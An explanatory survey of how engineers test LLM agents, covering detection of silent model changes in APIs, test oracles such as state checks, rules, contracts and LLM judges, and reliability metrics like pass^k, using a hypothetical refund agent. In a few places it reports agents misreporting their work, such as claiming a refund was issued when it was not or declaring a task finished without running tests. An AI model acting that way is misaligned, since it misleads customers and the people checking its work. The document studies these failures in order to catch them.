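*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) introduces Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), a method that does not need log-probabilities. It uses "border inputs", which are prompts for which two or more tokens are tied, or nearly tied, as the model's most likely first token.

The method depends on a low sampling temperature. If only two tokens are in contention and the first scores d higher than the second, its probability at temperature T is 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T)). When the tokens tie, d is 0 and the probability is 50%. If a tiny change to the model raises d to 0.01, the probability at a temperature of 1 rises to 50.25%, which would take a huge number of samples to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, so the second token almost never appears.

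The same change doesn't show in the output if the first token already led by a wide margin, since the model would pick that token before and after the change. Chauvin and colleagues prove more generally that, as temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio for a small change falls to zero if one token leads alone, and grows without limit for almost any change if several tokens tie. Limited numerical precision and small variations between runs make exact ties common in practice, although in theory they should almost never occur.

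An engineer finds border inputs by sending very short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping those whose first output token varies. The engineer then samples each border input 50 times as a reference. Each later check sends five border inputs three times, for 15 requests in all.

Suppose the refund agent's model begins its response to one border input with "Hello" half the time and "Hi" the other half. If the shop took three samples and raised an alarm whenever either word was missing, the chance of a false alarm on an unchanged model would be 2 × (1/2)³, or 25%. With five such prompts, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − (3/4)⁵, or about 76%.

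B3IT therefore computes the total variation distance between the new frequencies and the reference, and averages it over the prompts. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences. It is 1/6 if the three samples contain both words and 1/2 if they contain only one. An unchanged model gives an average of (3/4 × 1/6) + (1/4 × 1/2) = 1/4, while a model that now always returns "Hello" gives 1/2 every time.

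If the five prompts behave independently, an unchanged model shows only one word for each of them once in every 1,024 (4⁵) checks on average. With hourly checks, that would happen eight or nine times a year. A real change persists, so the researchers looked for shifts that lasted for days.

### Accuracy and cost

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues built TinyChange, a benchmark for comparing detection methods. It makes many slightly altered copies of a model by training it further, deleting some of its weights or adding random noise to them. The smallest training change is a single step on one example.

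The table gives accuracy as the area under the ROC curve (AUC). This is the probability that a test of an altered model gives a higher number than a test of the original, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Costs are for hourly monitoring at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices.

| Method | Needs log-probabilities? | AUC | Cost per year | Models in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Yes | 0.915 | $0.14 | 5 |
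| B3IT | No | 0.90 | $2.20 | 9 |
| Model equality testing, temperature 0 | No | 0.88 | $67 | 9 |
| 100 algebra questions | No | 0.878 | $332 | 5 |
| Model equality testing, temperature 1 | No | 0.670 | $146 | 5 |

The rows with five models come from the log-probability study and those with nine come from the B3IT study, which also used a wider range of alterations, so small differences between the two groups mean little. The difference in cost is large enough to trust. Model equality testing at temperature 0 reached an AUC of only 0.61 on a budget of about $2.20 a year. But the same research group designed the benchmark and both of the cheapest methods, and none of the models had more than 9 billion parameters. Methods also score higher on the benchmark for detecting alterations that might never affect a customer.

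### Changes found on live services

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues tracked 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. Each hour, they compared two neighbouring windows of 24 samples. They reported a change only if the difference was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. This strict rule avoids most false alarms, but it could miss small or gradual changes.

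They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Because they followed some endpoints longer than others, the fairest comparison is changes per endpoint-year (one endpoint tracked for one year).

| Provider | Changes per endpoint-year | Suspected changes | Endpoints | Endpoint-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 2.2 | 9 | 14 | 4.1 |
| Lambda | 1.9 | 6 | 18 | 3.2 |
| Azure | 1.3 | 2 | 4 | 1.6 |
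| Crusoe | 1.0 | 1 | 4 | 1.1 |
| Nebius | 0.9 | 7 | 36 | 8.2 |
| Chutes | 0.8 | 11 | 71 | 13.0 |
| xAI | 0.4 | 1 | 14 | 2.8 |
| OpenAI | 0.0 | 0 | 19 | 6.9 |
| Hyperbolic | 0.0 | 0 | 8 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek | 0.0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| All | 0.86 | 37 | 189 | 42.8 |

The counts for individual providers are too small to rank them reliably. OpenAI's count of zero, for example, is compatible with a true rate of about 0.4 changes per endpoint-year. All but three of the changes affected models with public weights, which users might expect to be the most stable because anyone can download a fixed copy.

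The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, but Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Nebius's statement makes the findings more plausible but does not confirm any of them.

In the B3IT study, Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes, one of which was confirmed. They counted a change if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four. The distance is 1 if new tokens replace both of the original two, but close to 0.5 if the tie breaks in favour of one of them, so this rule may have missed some small changes.

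Together AI's changelog explains one of the eight changes. On 29 January 2026, the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. Two more changes, at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud, affected a DeepSeek model that Together AI had replaced on its own service on 23 January, so those companies may have made the same swap. The other five have no public explanation.

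Eight changes in 53 endpoints over 23 days is about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the log-probability study. The period was short, and the researchers chose cheap endpoints and used a different rule, so the higher rate doesn't show that changes have become more frequent.

### Harmless alarms and missed changes

A detected change may not affect customers. On one Chutes endpoint, the names of the returned tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change to the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The size of a difference is only a rough guide to harm. When Gao and colleagues compared endpoints on a programming benchmark, the MMD accounted for about 39% of the variation in their accuracy differences. An alarm is a reason to rerun the behavioural tests to establish whether the agent got worse.

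B3IT can also miss important changes. The routing fault that Anthropic reported in 2025 initially affected 0.8% of requests to one model. If each of B3IT's 15 requests had independently faced that chance of being misrouted, the chance of at least one reaching a wrong server would have been about 11%, and one odd answer would not have counted as a lasting shift. A test of the first token would also fail to detect that a provider had made the model stop sooner to shorten its answers. The prompt "x" contains no image, so it could not have revealed the image-encoding fault in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

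The cheap methods are hardest to use on the models that many agents now run on. These models often reason before they answer, and some providers hide the reasoning, so a test cannot read the first token the model produces. The B3IT researchers could not test two endpoints on Amazon's cloud platform for this reason. B3IT also needs a temperature near zero, which developers can no longer set on GPT-6 Astra or on Anthropic's newest API version. Log-probability tracking avoids the temperature problem but works only where the provider returns log-probabilities. For other models, developers have to compare longer answers or tool choices. A full AgentProv audit takes 1,000 requests and costs less than a dollar at typical prices, which is affordable weekly but would be expensive if run every hour.

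A dishonest provider could recognise the test requests and send only those to the genuine model. Zhu and colleagues use ordinary prompts to make the tests harder to recognise. A provider could also hide a swap by sending only some of the requests to the substitute model. In Wang, Zhao and colleagues' experiments, a provider that secretly substituted GPT-4o mini for GPT-4o escaped detection when it still served at least half of the requests with GPT-4o.

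All these methods send their own requests directly to the provider, without the shop's system prompt, tools, stored memory or refund policy. They would not have detected the faults in Anthropic's harness that made Claude Code worse in March and April 2026, because the API had not changed. They would also miss it if a colleague rewrote the refund policy or a courier changed its date format.

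## How a test decides whether behaviour was correct

An oracle is what decides whether a run was correct. For a calculator, the oracle can be a list of right answers. The refund agent has no such list, because its runs can differ and still be acceptable. It can read the refund policy before or after it looks up the order, and it can word its reply in many ways. Software researchers use the term "oracle problem" for the difficulty of working out the right output for an input. A test that compares the agent's reply with one expected reply fails most good runs. It also passes bad runs, such as the earlier one in which the agent paid without checking the policy.

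### Regressions that the output hides

Suppose the shop also requires its agent to confirm a customer's identity before paying. A colleague shortens the system prompt, and the agent stops doing this:

```text
Before: verify_customer > look_up_order > read_policy > pay_refund($80) > reply
After:  look_up_order > read_policy > pay_refund($80) > reply
```

In the shop's tests, the person writing is always the customer, so both versions make the same payment and send the same reply. Checking the reply or the payment record therefore cannot distinguish the two versions. In live use, the new version would act on a request from anyone who knew an order number.

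An agent can also give the right answer without calling any tool. If a customer asks how long they have to return something, the agent may answer "30 days" because that period is common in its training data. The same answer will be wrong if the shop changes its return period.

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) looked for unsupported answers by asking three models where functions and classes were defined in public code. For the two larger models, about half of the answers were correct but contained a name, file path or number that appeared in no tool output. None of their answers was both correct and fully supported. A single such detail made an answer count as unsupported, so an unsupported answer does not show that the model skipped its tools. Accuracy fell from 52% on popular code to 24% on obscure code, which suggests that the models often relied on memory. Obscure projects also differ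 in size and complexity, which may explain part of the drop.

### Checks on the final state

A state check compares the database after a run with the state it should be in. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) used this method in *τ-bench*, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline and a shop. For the refund agent, the test would look for exactly one $80 refund on the right order and no other change. The agent can use any wording and take any steps that lead to this result. The test also catches an agent that tells the customer it has issued the refund when it hasn't, which *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) calls false success.

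State checks are weak when nothing should change. If a customer asks for a refund after 45 days, the payment record should stay as it was, so an agent that crashes without changing it would pass the check. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks. The shop can catch such failures by also requiring a reply that refuses the refund.

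A state check also passes the agent that skips the identity check. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) re-examined τ-bench runs that had counted as successes for three models. Depending on the model and domain, 27% to 78% of these runs contained a violation, such as breaking a policy or misreporting it to the customer. The exact percentages depend heavily on one judge, because GPT-5, which was also one of the three models tested, labelled the runs. The researchers examined 131 cases by hand.

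### Rules about actions

Engineers can write rules that require a tool call, forbid one, or specify the order of two calls. In an example from the software company Red Hat, each test question for a customer-support agent has a list of expected tools. A question comparing two plans must lead to a price lookup, and "Hello" must lead to no tool call.

The refund agent must not make a payment before an identity check. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events, this rule is ¬pay W verify, where ¬ means "not" and W means "unless and until". Elkoussy and Perez's language, AgentLTL, is based on this kind of logic and allows variables, so a rule can also require the check and the payment to concern the same customer. A program that applies such a rule to the same trace always gives the same verdict.

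Rule-based tests catch only the faults that someone thought to write a rule for. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) simulated a refund desk with a scripted agent that always acts correctly, then made 300 faulty runs, each by changing one thing in a correct run. A set of eight rules caught every example of four kinds of fault, including refunds issued without the required eligibility check. The rules missed every run in which the agent looked up the order again instead of reading the policy, because no rule required it to read the policy. They also missed every reply that contained an invented promise, because no rule checked the text of replies.

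Mohammadi later added a rule that required the full sequence of tools. It caught all 50 runs in which the policy went unread, but it also flagged 27 of 47 runs by a real agent that had broken no other rule. The shop should therefore require a set order only where order matters, such as checking identity before payment.

### Reference trajectories

A reference trajectory is a run that someone has accepted as correct. Under strict comparison, a new run must contain the same calls with the same arguments in the same order. This is easy to set up because one good recording is enough, but it fails an agent that reads the refund policy before the customer's order if the reference run read them the other way round.

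In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) found this problem in τ-bench. One task required changes to a booking's flight, passenger and baggage, and the answer key listed them in only one order. They replaced that single order with three acceptable orders. A test can also compare calls more loosely by ignoring extra ones or checking only those that change something, such as payments.

Their statistics seem to support that last option. When Claude Sonnet 4 worked on the airline tasks, each extra mismatch in the number of state-changing calls cut the odds of success by 96%, compared with 19% for calls that only read data. But τ-bench judges success mainly by the final state of the database, so read-only calls were bound to matter less. The refund agent's identity check only reads data, so a test that compared only payments would not detect that the agent had skipped it.

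Another loose method counts the edits that turn one trajectory into the other. In the version that Elkoussy and Perez use for training, an added, missing or replaced call counts as 1, and a call to the right tool with different arguments counts as 0.5. If the refund agent skipped the identity check, that would count as 1, and so would a harmless second look at the order, while paying $800 instead of $80 would count as only 0.5.

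### Metamorphic relations

Sometimes nobody knows the right output for a request, but the outputs for two related requests should still be related in a known way. Such a requirement is a metamorphic relation, and engineers have long used them to test compilers and search engines. CheckList's name swaps worked on the same principle. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, adapts the method to agents' multi-step runs. For the refund agent, the relations might be:

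| Change to the test | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Reword the message or change the customer's name | Same decision and amount |
| Move the delivery from 29 days ago to 31 | A refund becomes a refusal |
| Raise the price from $199 to $201 | The agent now asks staff for approval |
| List two broken items in the opposite order | Same two refunds |

These tests can reveal that an agent treats similar customers differently or ignores a limit, and one relation can generate hundreds of tests. They miss faults that affect both runs equally. For example, an agent that never checks identity satisfies every row, and one that refuses everybody satisfies the first row.

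Two runs can also violate a relation by chance. If the agent approves a valid request 90% of the time whatever the customer's name, two runs with different names will disagree 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time, so engineers have to compare approval rates over repeated runs.

### Behavioural contracts

A behavioural contract lists the conditions that must hold before, after and throughout an agent's actions. The idea comes from ordinary programming, where Bertrand Meyer developed "design by contract" in the 1980s. A contract for the refund agent might read:

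```yaml
before paying:
  - the agent has confirmed the customer's identity
  - delivery was no more than 30 days ago
  - staff have approved any amount above $200
after paying:
  - the order has exactly one new refund
  - the amount matches the price of the returned item
always:
  - total refunds never exceed what the customer paid
```

The contract combines rules about actions with checks on state, and otherwise lets the agent choose its steps. The agent that skips the identity check breaks the first condition. Bhardwaj uses contracts to decide whether regression tests pass, and can check stored traces against them without paying to run the agent again. A company can also enforce some of these conditions on live runs.

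Contracts share the weakness of all written rules. Elkoussy and Perez note that experts must write them and that a mistake in a rule carries over into every score. The scoring also matters. Their compliance score is:

compliance = 1 − (total weight of broken rules / total weight of all rules)

With six equally weighted conditions, an agent that skips the identity check still scores 83%. This scoring is useful for tracking gradual progress but too lenient for deciding whether to release a payment agent. Cao and colleagues instead disqualify a run for any serious violation.

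### Errors in the answer key

Many oracles depend on an answer key, which can be wrong. Princeton HAL, a public leaderboard for agents, has a *Benchmark* page for the original τ-bench airline tasks that lists 24 of the 50 as having known problems in their grading or description. These include wrong passenger details, keys that require what the policy forbids, ambiguous instructions and requests for dates already past, so not all 24 are cases of a wrong key. Princeton HAL offers the other 26 as a cleaner test.

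*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a case from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. A customer asked to cancel two reservations and wanted the total cost of the others. The agent made the right changes and correctly added $402 and $306 to get $708. It still failed the test because the answer key required "1628", a total that included the reservations the customer had asked to cancel.

After Cuadron and colleagues corrected the answer keys and clarified the instructions, GPT-5's airline score rose from 45.3% to 78.9%. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, also found that faulty tasks had greatly lowered airline scores. In a regression test, an uncorrected error in the key may lower the old and new scores equally. But if the key contradicts the policy, an agent that starts to follow the policy more closely will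 fail the task, and its improvement will look like a regression.

The policy may allow several answers. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) found this in seven of τ²-bench's 50 airline tasks. The policy forbade changing a basic economy flight but allowed a cabin upgrade, and it did not state whether a customer could upgrade and then change the flight. GPT-5 succeeded in 32.1% of runs on the seven tasks and 64.5% on the rest, while two other models scored only about five points lower on the seven than on the rest. A later version, τ³-bench, revised all seven tasks but resolved the upgrade question in opposite ways in two of them.

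Auditors can disagree about whether a key is wrong. Cuadron and colleagues consider compensating a delayed passenger who has not changed or cancelled the booking an error, whereas Cao considers the policy clause ambiguous. The refund shop's policy has a similar gap if it doesn't specify whether two $150 refunds on one order need approval. Adding a sentence to the policy would settle the question for both the agent and every test.

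### LLM judges

An LLM judge is a language model that grades another model's output or trajectory. It can assess things that are hard to capture in a rule, such as whether a refusal is clear and polite. Its verdict depends on the information it is given.

Mohammadi gave one judge, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, only the customer's request and the agent's reply. On four kinds of fault that left the reply unchanged, the judge flagged 34% to 76% of the faulty runs. It flagged the matching correct runs just as often because the text was identical. Mohammadi therefore subtracts the flag rate on correct runs from the rate on faulty ones, which gave zero for these faults.

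When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 correct runs. It was much worse at checking the reply. It always caught one of four invented promises, but it caught the other three in only one of 42 faulty runs. A smaller judge flagged every correct run.

A judge that raises no false alarms in 100 runs could still have a false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of live runs were faulty, only 55% of the judge's alarms would be real.

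Researchers often measure a judge by how often it agrees with people, but this can mislead. If people accept 94% of the refund agent's runs, a judge that accepts everything agrees with them 94% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here observed and chance agreement are both 94%, so κ is 0. Perfect agreement gives 1.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges with about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, where people choose the better of two answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest κ, 0.51, although it matched people's choices 85% of the time. Norman and colleagues attribute such gaps to chance agreement, which they put at about one third, but that alone would only lower 85% to a κ of about 0.78. Much of the remaining gap is probably because the 85% leaves out pairs that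 people rated as ties. On JudgeBench, where answers are objectively right or wrong, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a κ of 0.875.

A judge can also be consistent but biased. Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability of 0.992, yet it chose the answer in one of the two positions about 69% of the time, even though it judged each pair in both orders. For Claude Opus 4.6 the figure was 50.4%. Preference for longer answers, a common fault in older judges, was negligible in all 21 judges.

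These judges had reasoning switched off and compared pairs of text answers, so the results may not apply to agents' trajectories. For tool calls, *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) reports only moderate agreement between judges (κ ≈ 0.42).

A good judge is of little use if its findings don't affect the verdict. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied a food-ordering agent whose judge noted a suspected fault in 125 of 220 conversations. The judge filed 113 of its 114 notes about order confirmation or the shopping cart under "brand voice" because the scoring form had no suitable category. The release check did not use the judge's scores and passed all 220 conversations.

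### When the judge changes

A new judge can make an unchanged agent appear better or worse. *The Coin Flip Judge* (2026) found that a judge agreed with itself 86% of the time at temperature 1, while different judges agreed with each other 76% of the time. Keeping the same judge model may not keep results stable. When Mohammadi ran the reply-only judge's prompt on newer serving software, the judge's flag rate on the four hidden faults went from 34–76% to 20–26%.

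Suppose the refund shop changes its agent and its judge in the same week. Its old report shows a 94% pass rate and its new one 88%. If it has kept the old trajectories and the old judge, it can grade both sets of runs with both judges:

| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Old agent's runs | 94% | 89% |
| New agent's runs | 93% | 88% |

In this invented example, the judge accounts for five of the six points lost and the agent for one. Regrading stored runs costs much less than rerunning the agent.

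The shop should record the judge's model, prompt and settings in its manifest, and use a pinned snapshot where it can. Kirgis and colleagues recommend also storing what the grader saw, its scoring instructions and its decision. A fixed set of human-graded runs, including planted faults and their correct counterparts, can show whether a new judge is better or merely stricter.

If the judge compares old and new runs side by side, it should see each pair in both orders. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the order changed. Asking the same judge several times helps little, because it tends to repeat its mistakes. For one small judge, a majority of five votes raised accuracy from 46.3% to only 48.2%.

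### Google's tests for coding agents

Google's engineers combine several of these oracles. They suggest starting with one recent mistake, such as a coding agent that declared a task finished without running the tests. If the task has one obvious solution, they write a strict rule about the missing action. For complex tasks, they advise against a fixed tool sequence and suggest a judge that assesses whether the agent's steps solved the problem safely. They run the tests in batches and track the pass rate, because a single failure may be noise.

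Their sample test asks an agent about the weather in Mountain View and passes if the agent calls its search tool, however it words the answer. The test catches an agent that answers from memory, but an agent that searches and then ignores the result still passes. Another rule could require the temperature in the reply to appear in the search results.

Google also suggests letting a model rewrite the agent's prompt until a failing test passes, while the other tests check for new faults. If the weather test were the only one, the model could pass it by telling the agent to search before every reply, which Red Hat's "Hello" test would catch. Google doesn't report how many regressions its tests have caught, and it still uses end-to-end benchmarks alongside them.

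## Measuring whether an agent repeats its behaviour

An oracle gives a verdict on one run. The refund agent may correctly pay for the broken headphones in that run and still refuse when another customer sends the same message. To find out how often this happens, engineers run each task several times and compare the verdicts, the steps and the costs.

### Why identical requests get different answers

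The most obvious cause is sampling, in which the serving software deliberately picks each token partly at random. Setting the temperature to zero should remove this variation.

In practice, answers still differ at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes sending a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at this setting. The model gave 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

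The cause is rounding, which makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. When engineers at Thinking Machines repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip, they got identical numbers each time. The operations that generate a model's text also do not depend on which of the chip's cores finishes first. Thinking Machines therefore rejects the explanation, assumed by many engineers, that the order varies because cores finish their work at unpredictable times.

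The order of the additions depends on the batch size. In a large batch, each core can add up the numbers for its own requests. In a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so the software splits a single sum between several cores and then adds the partial results. This changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, so the refund agent could answer the same message differently at busy and quiet times.

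Conditions also differ between runs. The order-lookup tool may time out in one run and work in the next. In tests with simulated customers, the customer's messages vary as well as the agent's replies. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) notes this about τ-bench. Failing to reset the database between runs adds further variation, because if the agent refunds the headphones in the first run, it should refuse to refund them in the second.

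### Making the arithmetic repeatable

Thinking Machines rewrote the three operations in which a model adds up long lists of numbers so that they always add in the same order, whatever the batch size. With this "batch-invariant" software, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a speed test of a smaller Qwen model on one chip, 1,000 requests took about 60% longer with the faster of two batch-invariant versions than with the standard software (42 seconds rather than 26). Thinking Machines had made little effort to optimise either version, so the difference could shrink.

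Repeatable arithmetic helps an engineer reproduce and study a failure. However, only the server's operator can install it, so the shop cannot add it to a model it rents. It also doesn't make the agent correct. If an agent approves a valid refund in 90% of runs, removing the variation makes it give the same answer to that message every time, and that answer could be a refusal. A customer who writes "earphones" instead of "headphones" may still get a different decision.

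### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Suppose an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, and its runs are independent. Two measures describe what happens over k runs:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k, the chance that at least one run succeeds

pass^k = p^k, the chance that all k runs succeed

Pass@k suits a programmer who can generate ten versions of a program and keep one that passes the tests. A refund agent gets one attempt with each customer, so pass^k, which requires all k attempts at a task to succeed, is closer to what a shop needs. Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k in 2024 along with τ-bench. The best agents then, such as those using GPT-4o, solved fewer than half of the tasks on average, and their pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%.

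Engineers have to estimate p, but raising the observed success rate to the power k overestimates pass^k on average. The usual estimate is instead the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. If the refund agent succeeds in five runs out of six, there are 15 ways to choose four runs, and five of them leave out the failure. The estimated pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%, whereas (5/6)⁴ gives 48%.

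For a whole test suite, engineers calculate pass^k for each task and then average the results. They cannot work out pass^k from the average success rate alone. For example, an agent that always solves the same nine tasks in ten and always fails the tenth has the same average success rate as an agent with a 90% chance on every task, but their pass^k scores differ when k is greater than 1.

| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
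|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| pass@8 | 0.90 | more than 0.99 |
| pass^8 | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| Outcome consistency | 1.00 | 0.64 |

Both agents mishandle one request in ten, so pass^8 does not measure the total number of mistakes. The metric still matters because the two agents need different remedies. If the steady agent always fails on gifts, the shop can find that out and have its staff handle those requests. The erratic agent's failures have no such pattern. Retrying would usually work, but the shop would first have to notice the failure, and by then the agent may have paid the wrong person.

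pass^k falls when an agent is either inaccurate or erratic, so *SEATauBench* (2026), a version of τ²-bench for Southeast Asian languages, divides it by the average success rate. For k = 8, this ratio is 1.00 for the steady agent and 0.48 for the erratic one.

Pan, Hong and Xie also recommend reporting how often all k runs succeed. They would count a run as a success if the agent notices that its reasoning lacks support and passes the case to a person. The refund shop therefore has to decide how to score such handovers before it calculates pass^k, because the same agent could get very different values depending on that choice.

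### Consistency of outcomes, steps and costs

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, define a measure that ignores whether the agent is right and looks only at whether it agrees with itself. The variance of a pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half. Outcome consistency is one minus the variance as a share of that maximum:

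1 − p(1 − p) / 0.25 = (2p − 1)²

An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. At a success rate of p = 0.9, the score is 0.8², or 0.64. The overall score is the average over all tasks.

The original preprint used a faulty formula that gave zero to any task on which even one run disagreed with the others. The team corrected it for the final paper after four readers reported the error, so the older scores are not comparable with the new ones. The corrected formula describes the completed runs without estimating what more runs would show, so it overstates an erratic agent's consistency when there are few runs. For example, an agent that succeeds half the time on every task would score 0.20 on average over five runs, because some sets of five contain mostly successes or mostly failures by chance.

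Trajectory consistency compares the steps. Suppose the refund agent handles the same request twice:

```text
Run 1: verify_customer > look_up_order > read_policy > pay_refund > reply
Run 2: verify_customer > read_policy > look_up_order > pay_refund > reply
```

One score compares the share of each kind of action in the two runs. The shares here are identical, so the score is 1. The other score compares the order of the actions. It is 1 minus the number of edits needed to turn one sequence into the other, divided by the length of the longer sequence. Two of the five steps need replacing, so this score is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. Princeton's *Methodology* page defines both scores for successful runs only, because failed runs may differ for unrelated reasons.

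Resource consistency covers cost, time and the number of calls. To score it, engineers divide the standard deviation of each by its mean, average the results to get v, and calculate e^(−v). If the amounts typically vary by half their mean, the score is e^(−0.5), or about 0.61. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a data-analysis agent that uses 1,000 tokens in one run and 50,000 in the next for the same request, which makes it hard for a company to budget.

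### Fifteen models, five runs per task

Rabanser and colleagues, all at Princeton University, tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web browsing, files and code, and the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that have no known errors. Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers set the temperature to zero except for reasoning models, which do not support that setting and ran with their defaults.

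Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the results, averaging each agent's scores over the two benchmarks. The table gives the range across the 15 agents. The last two rows cover the agents' confidence in their own work.

| Measure | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Mix of actions | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Order of actions | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Resource consistency | 0.68 | 0.81 |
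| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| Discrimination | 0.54 | 0.75 |

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months. Overall reliability, which combines consistency, predictability and robustness to altered conditions, improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The tracker's pages *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* show accuracy rising from 60.3% to 79.5%, while outcome consistency rose only from 0.80 to 0.83.

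Consistency also depends on the kind of task. GPT-5.5 has an overall consistency of 0.84 on τ-bench and 0.61 on GAIA, according to Princeton's *Agent* page for the model. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's small set of tools leaves fewer ways to go wrong than the open web does. Web pages can also change between runs, so some of the variation on GAIA may come from outside the agent.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers attribute this to larger models having more ways to solve a problem, and so varying more in which one they use. An agent can also score high by failing consistently. The least accurate agent in the study succeeded in 16.7% of its runs and still scored 0.80 for outcome consistency. On Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA* page, the agent ranked first solves only 34.7% of the tasks. A buyer who chose an agent by consistency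 alone could therefore get one that consistently fails.

All 15 agents scored higher for the mix of actions than for their order. Rabanser and colleagues call this "what but not when" and take it as a sign of unstable planning. But part of the gap comes from the formulas. If the refund agent looks up the order a second time before paying, the mix score stays above 0.98, but the order score falls to 0.83 even though the original steps are still in the same order. A low order score is also harmless when the steps can be done in any order, such as reading the policy and looking up the purchase.

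### Whether agents know when they will fail

After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Calibration measures whether these ratings match the agent's actual success rates. A perfectly calibrated agent succeeds on 80% of the tasks it rates at 80. Discrimination is the probability that the agent gave a higher rating to a task it got right than to one it got wrong, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

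An agent can be well calibrated and still do badly on the second measure. If the refund agent rates every case at 80 and gets 80% of them right, its calibration is perfect, but the ratings don't help the shop choose which cases to send to staff.

Calibration improved clearly over the two years. Older models often gave high confidence ratings to tasks they had failed, while the ratings from newer models, especially Claude models, were much closer to their real success rates. Discrimination did not improve noticeably on GAIA and got worse in some of the newest models. On τ-bench, it rose from 0.57 for GPT-5.2 to 0.72 for GPT-5.5. Setting aside low-confidence tasks on τ-bench did no better than chance at raising accuracy for most models, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed a modest benefit. These scores are rough because they are based on only 26 tasks.

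Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their two benchmarks cover only a small part of agents' work and that they tried only one harness on each. Their choice of measures, and of how to combine them, is partly subjective. They also warn that running agents at temperature zero may make them look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy. In earlier versions of the study, agents could find the correct answers to GAIA in a task file or on websites that had copied the benchmark. The team blocked access to these sources before the final version.

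### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Newer models have since done better on simpler work. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. Each model answered every question six times, without tools.

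The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. The five models averaged 85.8% on this measure, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Small differences between models grow when all 16 answers must be correct. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on all 16.

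Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and half from questions it got right only sometimes. If a model had a 97% chance of being right on every attempt, it would get 16 in a row only about 61% of the time. The real figures are higher because mistakes cluster on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra hardly varied, scoring 97.8% on a single try and 97.5% when it had to get the same question right four times.

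Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 35.3% on the 16-run measure at low reasoning effort and 67.6% at maximum effort, though at both settings it solved almost every family at least once. If a provider lowers the default effort, an agent could therefore become much less dependable while its score on a test that allows several attempts barely changes.

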